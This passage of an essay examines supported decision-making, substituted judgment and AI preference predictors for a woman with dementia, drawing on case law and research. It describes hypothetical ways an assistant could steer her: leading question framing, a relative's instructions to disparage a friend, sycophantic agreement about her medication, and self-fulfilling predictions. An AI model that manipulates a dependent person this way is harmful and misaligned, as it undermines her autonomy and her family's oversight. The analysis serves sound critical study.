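Some supporters also interpret what the person wants. Kansas and Delaware let supporters find out the person's wishes, and the UN describes them interpreting the person's signs and preferences where necessary. An old friend may know that Maria means no when she says "whatever you think". An assistant could learn this pattern from enough examples, but someone would have to tell it when it guessed wrong, and Maria may not be able to.

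### Kohn's criticism and the evidence

Kohn argues that these laws typically limit disabled people's rights and expose them to more risk of exploitation, though proponents present them as an advance for disabled people. People could already ask for help with decisions without a statute, and the new laws mainly give powers to the helpers, who are often relatives. Kohn says the laws spread because they appealed to families, disability advocates who distrusted professional care, and conservatives who wanted lower public spending and less interference in family life.

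Kohn also objects to a common definition of supported decision-making as a process in which the person always keeps control of the final decision. This definition assumes that the person has control, which is what needs to be proved. A daughter who talks her mother into moving house could call the conversation support, and on paper the mother would have decided.

Peterson, Karlawish and Largent (2020), in *Supported Decision Making With People at the Margins of Autonomy*, are more hopeful. They argue that supported decision-making is ideal for people whose abilities change over time, for whom guardianship may be inappropriate. In their model, the person and supporter identify which decisions need support, discuss what kind of help the person wants, and then make an agreement. This suits Maria, who may want no help with lunch, a reminder about her tablets, and a long conversation about an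 operation.

Kohn replied that little evidence showed that formal agreements help people put their will and preferences into effect. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent (2022) conceded the point about legal documents in their answer to several critics. They still insist on an explicit agreement because, like a promise, it lets each side know what to expect, and a supporter who breaks it betrays the other person's trust.

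Another critic, Leslie Francis, worried about overzealous or abusive supporters. Families who support adults with intellectual disabilities often organise decisions around a "life vision", a broad set of goals. Research cited by Peterson and colleagues found that relatives may create this vision largely by themselves. Peterson and colleagues respond that a person with Alzheimer's disease has usually formed such a vision decades before the illness, so the supporter only has to look after it. They admit that the person's present wishes may no longer fit those earlier goals.

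The evidence on outcomes is too thin to settle the argument. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making*, identified some of the questions that matter, including whether decisions match the person's wishes and whether they are good decisions. Few studies answer them:

- Karlawish and colleagues (2008) interviewed people with Alzheimer's disease in a drug trial, along with the relatives or friends who accompanied them. With that help, people judged unable to consent took as much part in decisions about research as those who could. The finding concerns how much they took part, and doesn't show that the decisions reflected their wishes.
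- *A realist review of medication optimisation of community dwelling service users* found that research on supported decision-making in serious mental illness is rare. In interview studies, the type and timing of professionals' support affected people's confidence and self-control.
- In England, Craigie and colleagues found 40 guidance documents on supporting decisions, but they also cite a review of the Mental Capacity Act that found the required support to be "rare in practice".
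- The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Annual Report on Supported Decision-Making Agreements* (2025) still recommends looking for other sources of data, four years after the state passed its law.

Kohn accepts that support probably increases people's sense of control, even if it doesn't bring decisions closer to their wishes. Earlier research links that sense of control to better mental and physical health. An AI supporter might produce the same feeling, but if it were also steering the person, the feeling would be misleading and a satisfaction survey wouldn't detect the problem.

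### How an assistant could steer Maria

Peterson and colleagues invent a couple, Jane and John, to show how hard it is to tell who made a supported decision. Jane has moderate symptoms of dementia, and her doctor has offered her a new drug with serious risks. She discusses it for a week with John and their daughter. At the next appointment, the doctor asks for her decision. Jane glances nervously at John, who nods and mouths "It's OK", and she says that she and her family have decided to decline. Peterson and colleagues see a decision spread across several people and many conversations, but the doctor sees only the glance, which a suspicious reader could take as Jane checking that she has the right answer.

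An assistant would have far more of these conversations with Maria than John has with Jane, usually with nobody else in the room. It could influence Maria's decisions without lying. If her calendar is free, "Thursday at three suits you. Shall I accept?" and "Would you rather keep Monday, or move to Thursday?" are both accurate, but the first makes it much easier to say yes.

California's elder abuse law defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result, so persuasion alone, such as Saks's father used, doesn't qualify. Courts must consider how vulnerable the person was, what authority the other party appeared to have, what tactics they used and how fair the outcome was. The tactics listed in the law include controlling someone's medication, their interactions with others and their access to information. Maria's assistant handles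 all three every day. This doesn't make the assistant abusive, but it gives whoever controls the assistant the means that an abuser would otherwise have to acquire.

Experiments with the general public suggest that AI systems can use personal information to persuade people more effectively. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online against either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64 percent of the debates where the two differed, but it had no statistically significant advantage without them. Maria's assistant would know far more about her, including what frightens her and when she is tired.

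*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personal information affected a model's persuasiveness less than how developers trained and instructed it. The study tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions alone added up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The result about instructions is more worrying for a family, because a relative with the password could write them. If Maria's daughter told the assistant to mention the friend's faults whenever Maria wanted to ring her, Maria might gradually stop asking, even though nobody had blocked her calls.

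An assistant can also do harm by agreeing too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. If Maria decided that her blood thinner was poisoning her, an assistant like this might agree, and she would like it more for agreeing.

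None of these experiments was designed to study people with dementia, and most of the persuasion concerned politics rather than medication or appointments. The effects on Maria could be larger, because she depends on the assistant and may not remember what it told her yesterday, or smaller, if she forgets its arguments too. Newer models are more capable than those tested, and their makers can train them to be less flattering, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effects.

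Financial conflicts of interest make this worse. A Texas supporter must act without self-interest, but the company behind an assistant may earn a commission on the taxi the assistant suggests, or sell the groceries itself, as Amazon does. Human supporters have conflicts too, and a 2026 act of the Connecticut General Assembly set up a working group whose tasks include finding ways to protect people from a supporter's financial or ethical conflicts of interest. One partial remedy would be to bar a company from earning anything on Maria's choice when its assistant explains her options.

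Software has one advantage over John. Nobody recorded what he said to Jane on their evening walks, but an assistant can record every word, and an independent reviewer could check the recordings for signs of pressure. The recordings would reduce Maria's privacy, so they would need strict limits.

A simpler check needs no recordings of her private conversations. Suppose the assistant asks Maria 20 harmless questions over a month, such as whether she wants soup or a sandwich, and names the two options in random order. If the order made no difference to her, she would pick the first option about ten times. If she picked it 16 times or more, which would happen by luck less than once in 100 such months, her answers would depend partly on how the assistant put the question. Her family would then have good reason to want someone she trusts present before the assistant acted on her yes to anything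 important.

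## Substituted judgment and best interests

Maria will sometimes be unable to make a decision, even with someone she trusts beside her. As her dementia progresses, she may become unable to understand what an operation is for, however patiently somebody explains it. Somebody else then has to decide, and that person needs a rule. *Substituted judgment* means choosing what Maria would have chosen, while *best interests* means choosing what is best for her, all things considered.

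Substituted judgment and best interests often lead to the same decision. They differ when a person would have chosen something that looks bad for them, and both are hard to apply when a person asks for something they used to refuse.

### From a family's income to a hospital bed

Substituted judgment began with *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), in which an English court let a guardian give a mentally ill man's surplus income to his needy relatives because it believed he would have done so if he had been of sound mind. In *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*, the law professor Frolik (2007) asks how such a gift is loyal to a man who may gain nothing from it. He compares it to cremating a dead man who asked for cremation. The man will never know, but the rest of us are reassured that somebody will follow our wishes too.

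American courts later applied the doctrine to medical treatment. Karen Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey, stopped breathing for at least two 15-minute periods one night in April 1975 and never regained awareness. A respirator kept her alive. Her father asked the courts to appoint him her guardian, with the power to have the respirator removed.

Quinlan was on a respirator, and witnesses reported that she had said she would not want to be kept alive this way. In *In re Quinlan*, Chief Justice Hughes (1976) agreed with the trial judge that these remarks were too remote and impersonal to show what she would choose. He still let her guardian and family give "their best judgment" on whether she would want the respirator removed. Her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she had no reasonable possibility of recovering awareness.

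These two parts of the ruling are hard to reconcile. If Quinlan's own words could not show her choice, it is unclear what her father should base his judgment on, other than having known her all her life. Hughes added that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves, but that is evidence about other people. The doctors expected her to die soon without the respirator, but she breathed unaided after they withdrew it and lived until 1985.

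### A man who had never had a view

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. He had a profound intellectual disability and communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976, doctors diagnosed a fatal form of leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 percent chance of a remission, which would probably last two to 13 months. The treatment would also make him very ill, and staff would probably have to restrain him to keep him from pulling out the drip. Without treatment, he would probably die within weeks or months, in little pain. His two sisters chose not to get involved.

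A judge ordered that Saikewicz receive no chemotherapy, and the state's highest court upheld the order that July. Saikewicz died in September. Justice Liacos (1977) later gave the court's reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*. The court held that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would have made if he had been competent, taking into account his present and future incompetence. Most people with his illness chose chemotherapy, but they understood why the treatment made them suffer and could hope to benefit from it. Saikewicz would have felt pain and fear without knowing why, so the court concluded that he would have refused treatment.

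Under the substituted judgment test, the court had to decide what Joseph Saikewicz would choose if he understood leukaemia and also knew that he would never understand it. Saikewicz had never been such a man, and he had never held a view on trading comfort for a longer life, whereas Quinlan's father could at least draw on years of conversation with her. The court relied on Saikewicz's age, the side effects, the low odds of success, the certainty of suffering and his inability to cooperate. These are best-interests reasons, because they are good reasons to think that chemotherapy would have been bad for him, but the court presented its own conclusion as his choice.

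The court came close to admitting the problem in a footnote, which quotes a law professor's warning that substituted judgment gives no "license to impute to him preferences he never had". The professor wrote that if nobody knows a person's preferences, the decider should ask what a reasonable person in that situation would want. The court also cited a 1969 Kentucky case in which judges let surgeons take a kidney from a man who could not consent. Those judges presumed he would have agreed because he, too, would benefit from the transplant, so they treated their judgment of what was good for him as his own preference.

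Liacos used the fiction because competent people may refuse treatment that only prolongs dying, and a rule that always required treatment would have denied Saikewicz the same right. The test also made the court consider how chemotherapy would feel to him. But a careful best-interests decision can also allow treatment to be withheld and consider the patient's own experience, and it makes the decider take responsibility. A judge who writes "he would have refused" doesn't have to defend the view that a few more months were not worth the suffering.

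Software could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose an assistant helps staff look after a man who has never used language, and its records show that he is calmer after an early night. Telling staff this is useful and accurate, but saying that he would choose to go to bed early attributes to him a decision he never made.

The doctrine has since spread to other treatments in Massachusetts. The Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014) lists court rulings that apply it to dialysis, abortion and antipsychotic drugs, which doctors prescribe to some people with dementia. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 5-306A*, an order authorising such treatment must have an expiry date, and a court must check at least once a year whether circumstances have changed so much that the person, if competent, would no longer consent.

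### The usual order of standards

Lawyers and medical ethicists usually apply three standards in order, moving to the next only when the one before gives no answer:

1. *The person's own instruction.* If Maria signed a document refusing a feeding tube while she was able to decide, her doctors should follow it, provided that it is valid and covers the situation.
2. *Substituted judgment.* If she left no instruction, the decider works out what she would have chosen from her known wishes, values and past decisions.
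3. *Best interests.* If that evidence runs out, the decider chooses what is best for her.

In hospitals, much of the difficulty is in the second step. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) write in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* that most clinical ethicists have asked what a patient would say if able to talk to them right now. The next section considers whether relatives can answer that question accurately.

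The decider's own values are not one of the three standards. Frolik considers whether a guardian could decide by his or her own values, and dismisses the idea as having no basis in law. Maria's daughter distrusts the friend, but her distrust alone doesn't justify blocking the friend's calls under any of the standards. She would need some reason to think that Maria would want the calls blocked or that the friend is harming Maria. Even then, the law may limit the daughter's power to stop contact.

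### An American statute and an English one

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states to adopt, puts substituted judgment before best interests in its 2017 guardianship act. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Updates to Guardianship for Incapacitated Adults* (2026), a bill built on the commission's text, a guardian must make the decision they reasonably believe the adult would make if able, unless it would unreasonably harm or endanger the adult's welfare or interests. If it would, or if the guardian can't work out what the adult would decide, the guardian must act in the adult's best interest. That means considering information from professionals, anything else the adult would have taken into account, and what a reasonable person in the adult's circumstances would consider, including the consequences for others.

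England uses a single standard, best interests. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests, and section 4 sets out how to determine them. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything the person wrote down while able to decide, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced the person. The decision-maker must also consider whether the person might regain capacity and decide later and, as far as practicable, involve the person and consult carers and any attorney. Section 4 doesn't rank these considerations. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that the purpose of the test is to see matters from the patient's point of view, which brings it closer to substituted judgment. Separately from this test, a valid advance refusal of medical treatment binds doctors.

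Suppose Maria has walked to early Mass every Sunday for 40 years, and she can no longer judge the risk of falling on ice. Under the American test, a guardian starts from what she would do, which is go, and must show unreasonable harm before stopping her. Under the English test, the decision-maker weighs her wish against the risk from the start. Either test might lead to somebody walking with her, but the English test would make it easier for a cautious relative to keep her at home.

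Both laws also leave open whether a person's past or present wishes should prevail when the two conflict. The American text directs guardians to consider an adult's "previous or current" preferences, and the English one refers to "past and present" wishes.

### Should anybody decide for someone else?

The UN committee that monitors the disability convention rejects both substituted judgment and best interests. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), it told states to replace substitute decision-making with support, and said that adding support while keeping guardianship was not enough. The committee objected to taking away a person's legal capacity even for a single decision, to appointing a decision-maker against the person's will, and to basing decisions on someone else's view of the person's "objective" best interests.

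The committee proposed another standard for cases where nobody can determine what a person wants after significant efforts. The people helping must then follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Like substituted judgment, this relies on the person's history and the people who know them. But the helper must work out what Maria wants as she is, rather than what she would choose if she were able, as under substituted judgment. The committee's standard also has no exception that lets a helper fall back on best interests when her wishes look harmful.

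The committee supports planning ahead, so it would not object to Maria choosing her daughter as her attorney. It would object if the power of attorney took effect because a doctor judged that Maria lacked mental capacity. In the committee's view, Maria herself should say in the document when it takes effect.

The convention doesn't settle whether the committee is right, because Article 12 never mentions substitute decision-making. *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a commentary on the article, traces this omission to the negotiations. Many states supported a Canadian proposal that would have let an authority appoint a representative for someone who could not exercise legal capacity even with support. A coalition of disability organisations opposed it. When the chair asked whether "100 per cent support" was not simply substitution, the coalition's representative replied that a need for 100 percent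 would become 99, then 98, and so on. The final wording allowed each side to read its own position into the text.

Both sides still argue from the history of the convention's negotiation. Amita Dhanda, a legal scholar who took part in it, concedes that the text of Article 12 does not prohibit substitute decisions, but says it should be read in light of the campaign that produced it. Other scholars reply that no state's representative explicitly called for abolishing substitute decisions. When they ratified the convention, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Estonia, Egypt and Singapore declared that they understood Article 12 to allow substitute decisions, guardianship or the removal of legal capacity.

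The coalition's answer suits a young man with an intellectual disability, who may need less help as he gains experience. It suits Maria much less well, because her need for help is likely to rise from 98 percent towards 100. *Article 12 CRPD* notes that people with dementia may be the main group affected in industrialised countries, yet they seem to have had little presence at the negotiations.

Scholars disagree about guardianship for people with severe intellectual disabilities. Martha Nussbaum wrote that society should give one such woman as many abilities and opportunities as possible directly, and secure the rest through a suitable guardianship. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner, writing for the Law Commission of Ontario, answer that good care from a guardian is no substitute for an equal right to decide. They would recognise someone's legal capacity if at least one person who knows them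 well can reasonably interpret their actions as expressing a will or intention. They quote Audrey Cole on her son Ian, who has a profound intellectual disability and usually needs prompting to touch anyone. When his father was in intensive care, Ian reached out and stroked his arm. Bach and Kerzner argue that people who know Ian can connect such acts to the story of his life and make transactions for him on that basis.

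This approach gives weight to the wishes of people whom ordinary capacity tests exclude, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever interprets those wishes. Maria's friend might say that Maria looks forward to their phone calls more than anything else. Maria's daughter might say that her mother was always wary of people who asked for favours, until the illness changed her. Both know her well, and the committee's standard offers no way to choose between them. It gives even less guidance for someone in Quinlan's condition, who expresses nothing to interpret.

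By 2026, much of the international guidance reflected the committee's position, but most national law did not. In *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation*, Xue and Chen (2026) compare two World Health Organization guides. The 2006 guide accepted substitute decisions for people assessed as lacking capacity, while the 2023 guide, which is not binding, calls for replacing such decisions with support. Xue and Chen largely welcome the newer guide but warn that ending coercion and recognising everyone's legal capacity could outpace the services available, and might even weaken people's rights in high-risk situations.

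Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 went further than any other national legislature by abolishing guardianship for disabled adults. In both countries, a judge can still appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express their will by any means. England and the US states still allow substitute decisions, though the Colorado bill would forbid full guardianship where a limited one would meet the person's needs.

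| | US uniform act (2017) | England's section 4 | General Comment No. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decider asks | What would she decide if she were able? | What is in her best interests? | What is the best interpretation of what she wants? |
| Weight of her wishes | They govern, within a limit | The decider must consider them, with no fixed weight | They govern |
| When harm justifies going against them | When following them would cause unreasonable harm | When it outweighs the other considerations | Never, if the only ground is her best interests |

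All three start from, or at least include, what the person wants. The dispute is over whether someone else may overrule the person to prevent serious harm. Abolition seems right for the many decisions where people lose their say merely because they express their wishes slowly or unusually. It is harder to defend where a person can't understand that a choice may kill them. Someone who follows the best interpretation of Maria's gesture, and so lets her bleed or have a stroke, has also made a grave decision, however the law classifies it.

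### Margo

The statutes leave open what to do when earlier and present wishes conflict. The best-known argument about this concerns Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in *Life's Dominion* (1993), drawing on a medical student's account. Margo enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book changed unpredictably from day to day. She liked peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted much the same picture again and again. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

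Dworkin then added an invented detail. Suppose that years earlier, while fully able, Margo had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. If she now caught pneumonia, should they give her antibiotics? He thought that respecting her meant following the document, for these reasons:

1. People have two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* concern how life feels, like the pleasure of a sandwich. *Critical interests* concern living by one's convictions about what makes a life good, such as staying independent or being a good parent.
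2. Critical interests matter more to how well a life goes as a whole, and events can damage them without the person noticing.
3. We respect people's choices, even foolish ones, because choosing lets them shape their lives according to their own character and values.
4. Margo can no longer do this, because she has lost any sense of her life as a whole. Her present wishes therefore lack the authority that an able person's choices have.
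5. She could do it when she signed the document, and nobody with that ability has revoked it since.
6. She is still the same person, so her earlier convictions still determine what is good for her.

Dworkin allowed that doctors might have other reasons to treat her. But he thought that if they did, they would be violating her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. She doubted that most people have critical interests of the kind Dworkin described, since many take life a day at a time. She also pointed out that Margo signed without knowing what her dementia would be like. Margo may have expected misery, and unlike a competent person who has misjudged the future, she can't reconsider. Dresser raised the possibility that Margo's memory and character have changed so much that the woman who signed was effectively a different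 person. Above all, she argued that letting Margo die would take a contented life from her for the sake of convictions she no longer holds. Dresser would base the decision on Margo's present welfare.

The objection from identity is the weakest of these, because if the present Margo were a different person, she would not own the earlier Margo's savings or be the mother of her children. Petrie-Flom Center's *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) acknowledges that many philosophers take the idea seriously, but argues that the law may still be justified in following the earlier person's choices. Dresser's point about ignorance is much stronger, because a document written in fear of an imagined future is poor evidence of what that future is actually like, and in Margo's case a mistake would be fatal.

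The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's fourth premise in 1999. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, that is, think them right or worthwhile, long after they have lost track of their life story. If she is right, Dworkin's argument applies only to people whose dementia is more advanced than Maria's is now.

### The ham sandwich

Few daily decisions resemble Margo's, but the same conflict can arise over food. Suppose Maria has not eaten meat since she was 20, and now she asks her assistant to add ham to the shopping list.

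The assistant should first support her in making the decision herself by telling her once, without pressing, that ham is meat and that she has long avoided it. If she says she had forgotten and no longer wants the ham, the conflict disappears. If she says she knows and wants some anyway, she has understood a simple decision and changed her mind, as people without dementia often do, and the assistant should order the ham. Dworkin and Dresser disagree only if she can't connect the ham with her old commitment, however someone explains it.

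Dworkin's answer would then depend on why she gave up meat. If she thought it wrong to kill animals, her vegetarianism was a critical interest, and eating ham would break a commitment of nearly 60 years even if she enjoyed it. If she simply disliked the taste, it was an experiential interest, and her tastes have changed. The assistant's shopping records could show that she never bought meat, but not why.

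Dresser would let Maria have the ham. She would enjoy it, and refusing would upset her for the sake of a principle she can't recall. Dresser's point about ignorance is weaker here than in Margo's case, since Maria knew what living as a vegetarian was like. But the stakes are far lower, and withholding the ham would mean overriding a clear request for harmless food based on a guess about Maria's reasons.

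For an everyday choice like this, the assistant should follow Maria's present request. Her earlier values should still guide whatever she hasn't asked about, so the assistant shouldn't start adding bacon to the weekly order because she once asked for ham. If she had kept the diet for religious reasons, or had written a note asking never to be given meat even if she begged for it, the assistant should pass the question to someone who knew her well. In England, the note would not be binding, because advance refusals cover only medical treatment, but it would be strong evidence of her past wishes, to weigh alongside her present request for ham.

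## Predicting what the person would choose

Someone who knew Maria well would have to work out whether she would have wanted the ham. Relatives face harder versions of this question in hospitals, and researchers have measured how often they answer it correctly. In a typical study, a patient who can still make her own decisions reads about a hypothetical illness and states whether she would want a particular treatment. Her *surrogate*, the person who would decide for her, reads the same description and predicts her answer. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of predictions that match the patient's answers.

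### How well relatives guess

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 imagined scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, nor were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

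Later work on dementia gives a similar average with a wide spread. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 percent, with about half the studies between 64 and 75 percent. They are more optimistic about the value of conversation, because five of the studies they reviewed found that conversations or other planning improved the guesses. Other studies found no such effect, so a family that has had the conversation can't be sure it knows what the person would choose.

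Some of the studies Clayton and colleagues reviewed asked about daily care as well as treatment. In one, a quarter of surrogates underestimated how much the person valued things such as who provides their care and taking part in social activities. Another found that agreement about such values declined slightly each year as the illness progressed. In a third, spouses predicted treatment wishes better than adult children did. Maria's daughter may still be right about the friend, but she could easily underestimate how much those phone calls matter.

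People also overestimate how well they know their partners' wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 older Swiss people believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners said. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 percent answered correctly, yet more than 80 percent felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

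### Predicting from people like her

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about imagined medical situations and record their age, sex, religion, education and other characteristics. When a patient could no longer decide, a doctor would enter her characteristics and get back a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that a woman like Maria would refuse a feeding tube.

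*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. It could be a discussion aid for relatives and doctors, a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that only compelling reasons can override. The weak default resembles level 4 on the scale of authority, except that the decision goes ahead if the surrogate, rather than the patient, doesn't object.

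Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first version that uses machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on data probably found in a hospital record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent.

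That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Meier and colleagues drew their couples from the same Swiss survey and 63.3 percent of them wanted resuscitation. A program that answered yes for everybody would have been right about 63 percent of the time. Nearly 95 percent wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the ability to decide, so a program that always predicted that choice would be more accurate than almost any relative, without using any information about the patient. An accuracy figure means little unless one knows how much people differ on the question.

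### A model of one person

Many critics also objected that, even if the statistical predictor guessed correctly, it would treat Maria as a sample of women her age and ignore her own reasons. In response, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor* (P4), a large language model trained further on material by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and recorded interviews. When asked about a treatment, this "digital psychological twin" would predict what the person would want and give reasons that relatives could check. It might, for example, cite a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

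According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), nobody had finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of a personalised preference predictor by early 2026. Earp and colleagues answer their critics at length and mostly argue for building one and testing whether it works. Two of those critics, Starke and Jox, had doubted that such a model could capture a patient's personal reasoning, but later helped build the Swiss predictor.

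As evidence that a P4 could work, Earp and colleagues cite a project in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. Earp and colleagues suggest that an accuracy of "something like 85%" would be much better than most relatives manage. But the project's 85 percent is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. If participants had, hypothetically, repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68 percent, the same score as the surrogates in 2006. The questions were also about social attitudes, not medical care.

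Other tests measure how much a model learns from a person's earlier choices, which are closer to the information a household assistant would have. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, generated 50 artificial patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 further choices with about 70 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose from 53 percent with five examples to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of moral decisions about allocating organs, 20 examples of a person's choices barely improved the language models' predictions. A small conventional model trained on the same 20 examples reached 82 percent. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but this result suggests that the examples contained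 enough information and that the problem was how the language models used them.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the approach faces the dilemma in its title. Maria's case shows why the worry is reasonable. If she once wrote to her sister that she would never accept a feeding tube, her family can read the letter and needs no prediction. If she never wrote anything relevant, a model can only base its prediction on things like her recipes and holiday plans. A program that finds the letter is still useful, because nobody is going to read 30 years of emails at a hospital bedside, so the dilemma is less damaging than it sounds. Once the letter is found, though, the family should rely on it, with its date and context, and the predicted percentage adds little.

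### Fifteen people train a proxy

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Singapore in which fifteen adults, aged 41 to 68, tried out such a proxy, an agent that ran on GPT-4o. They told the agent which activities they valued, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, the participant first decided whether to have resuscitation. The agent then showed its recommendation and reasons, and the participant said whether it matched what they would want. Their corrections went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

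The agent's recommendation matched the participant's original choice in 56 of 75 cases, or 75 percent. In another nine cases, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then changed their mind and agreed with it. Counting those nine, participants agreed with the agent in 65 cases, or 86.7 percent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project now developing a "patient co-pilot" from this work, gives the 86.7 percent figure.

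The agent may have changed those nine minds by reminding people of a value they had overlooked, as a good supporter would, or its fluent explanation may have talked them out of their own view. Sim and colleagues take the changes as a sign that influence ran in both directions. Whichever explanation is right, agreement measured after the agent has spoken can't show how well it predicts people's choices. Maria might change her mind more often than these participants, who were well educated and had no one rushing them.

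Some of the 15 wanted such an agent to help them clarify their values or rehearse difficult situations. Others wanted it to act as a legal proxy that would defend their wishes in a family dispute, or to speak for them only with a human's approval. Six could not name a person they trusted to act for them, which helps explain the agent's appeal.

### Twenty choices a day

Most people face a decision about resuscitation once, if ever, and nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has died. Maria's assistant, by contrast, could record thousands of her decisions within a year, because she chooses when to get up, what to eat, what to listen to and whom to ring. Since she is usually awake, it can also ask her whether a prediction was right.

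More data will probably make the predictions better, but a system that makes many predictions a day also has to meet a higher standard. Suppose a model predicts 20 of Maria's choices a day with 90 percent accuracy, far better than any relative in the studies above. It will make about two mistakes a day, or 730 a year. If the errors are independent, only about one day in eight will be free of mistakes. To make only one mistake a week, the model would have to be more than 99 percent accurate.

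Average accuracy also doesn't show which choices a program gets wrong. If Maria does the usual thing nine times out of ten, a program that always predicts the usual thing will be 90 percent accurate. But it will be wrong every time she wants something different, which is when she most needs somebody to listen.

Asking Maria about everything would exhaust her, so the assistant needs a way to decide when to ask. If *p* is the chance that a prediction is wrong, *C* the harm of a mistake and *A* the bother of a question, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *A*. At 90 percent accuracy, the assistant should ask whenever a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as an interruption. That would include cancelling a visit, but not choosing a radio station. Following this rule would still lead to too few questions, because it counts them only as a nuisance when Maria may like being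 asked.

Somebody also has to decide whether the model should predict what the person would actually choose or what their deeper values support. Earp and colleagues don't want their model to reproduce every choice a patient would make. If a man had refused injections only because needles terrified him, they would look to his deeper values and give him the medicine. A household model trained on behaviour will, by default, predict what the person usually does. If Maria signs up for an exercise class every month but usually finds a reason to stay at home, it will learn to cancel the class. The model will also favour her earlier preferences if it is trained only on records from before her dementia, and her present ones if it is trained only on last month's, so a technical setting could settle the dispute about Margo without anyone noticing.

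Asking the person is more useful than any of this data, and people who lose the ability to answer can regain it. American nursing homes regularly record residents' preferences about care and activities, sometimes by asking relatives or staff instead. Block and Roberts (2025), in *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, studied 40,799 residents for whom the person answering had changed between two assessments. About a third of them, nearly 14,000 people, had started answering for themselves after a relative or staff member had answered for them. Almost half of those who took over from a relative had dementia. An assistant that stopped asking Maria after a bad month would miss such a recovery.

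### When a prediction makes itself true

A model that only observes Maria can make wrong predictions without changing anything, but once the assistant acts on its predictions, it starts to produce the record it learns from.

Suppose Maria would like to go to a Tuesday lunch club four weeks out of ten. The model predicts each week that she will stay at home, so the assistant doesn't mention the club or offer to book a taxi. She thinks of it herself on only one of those four Tuesdays, and goes. After ten weeks, the log shows that she stayed at home nine times. The model therefore appears to be 90 percent accurate, although its predictions matched what she wanted only 60 percent of the time. If its makers retrain it on this log, it will assign a higher probability to her preferring to stay in.

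After a few months Maria's wishes may change as well. The people at the club stop expecting her, she forgets their names, and going starts to feel like an effort. When her daughter finally asks, Maria says she would rather stay at home, and she means it. The prediction is now correct, partly because the assistant acted on it.

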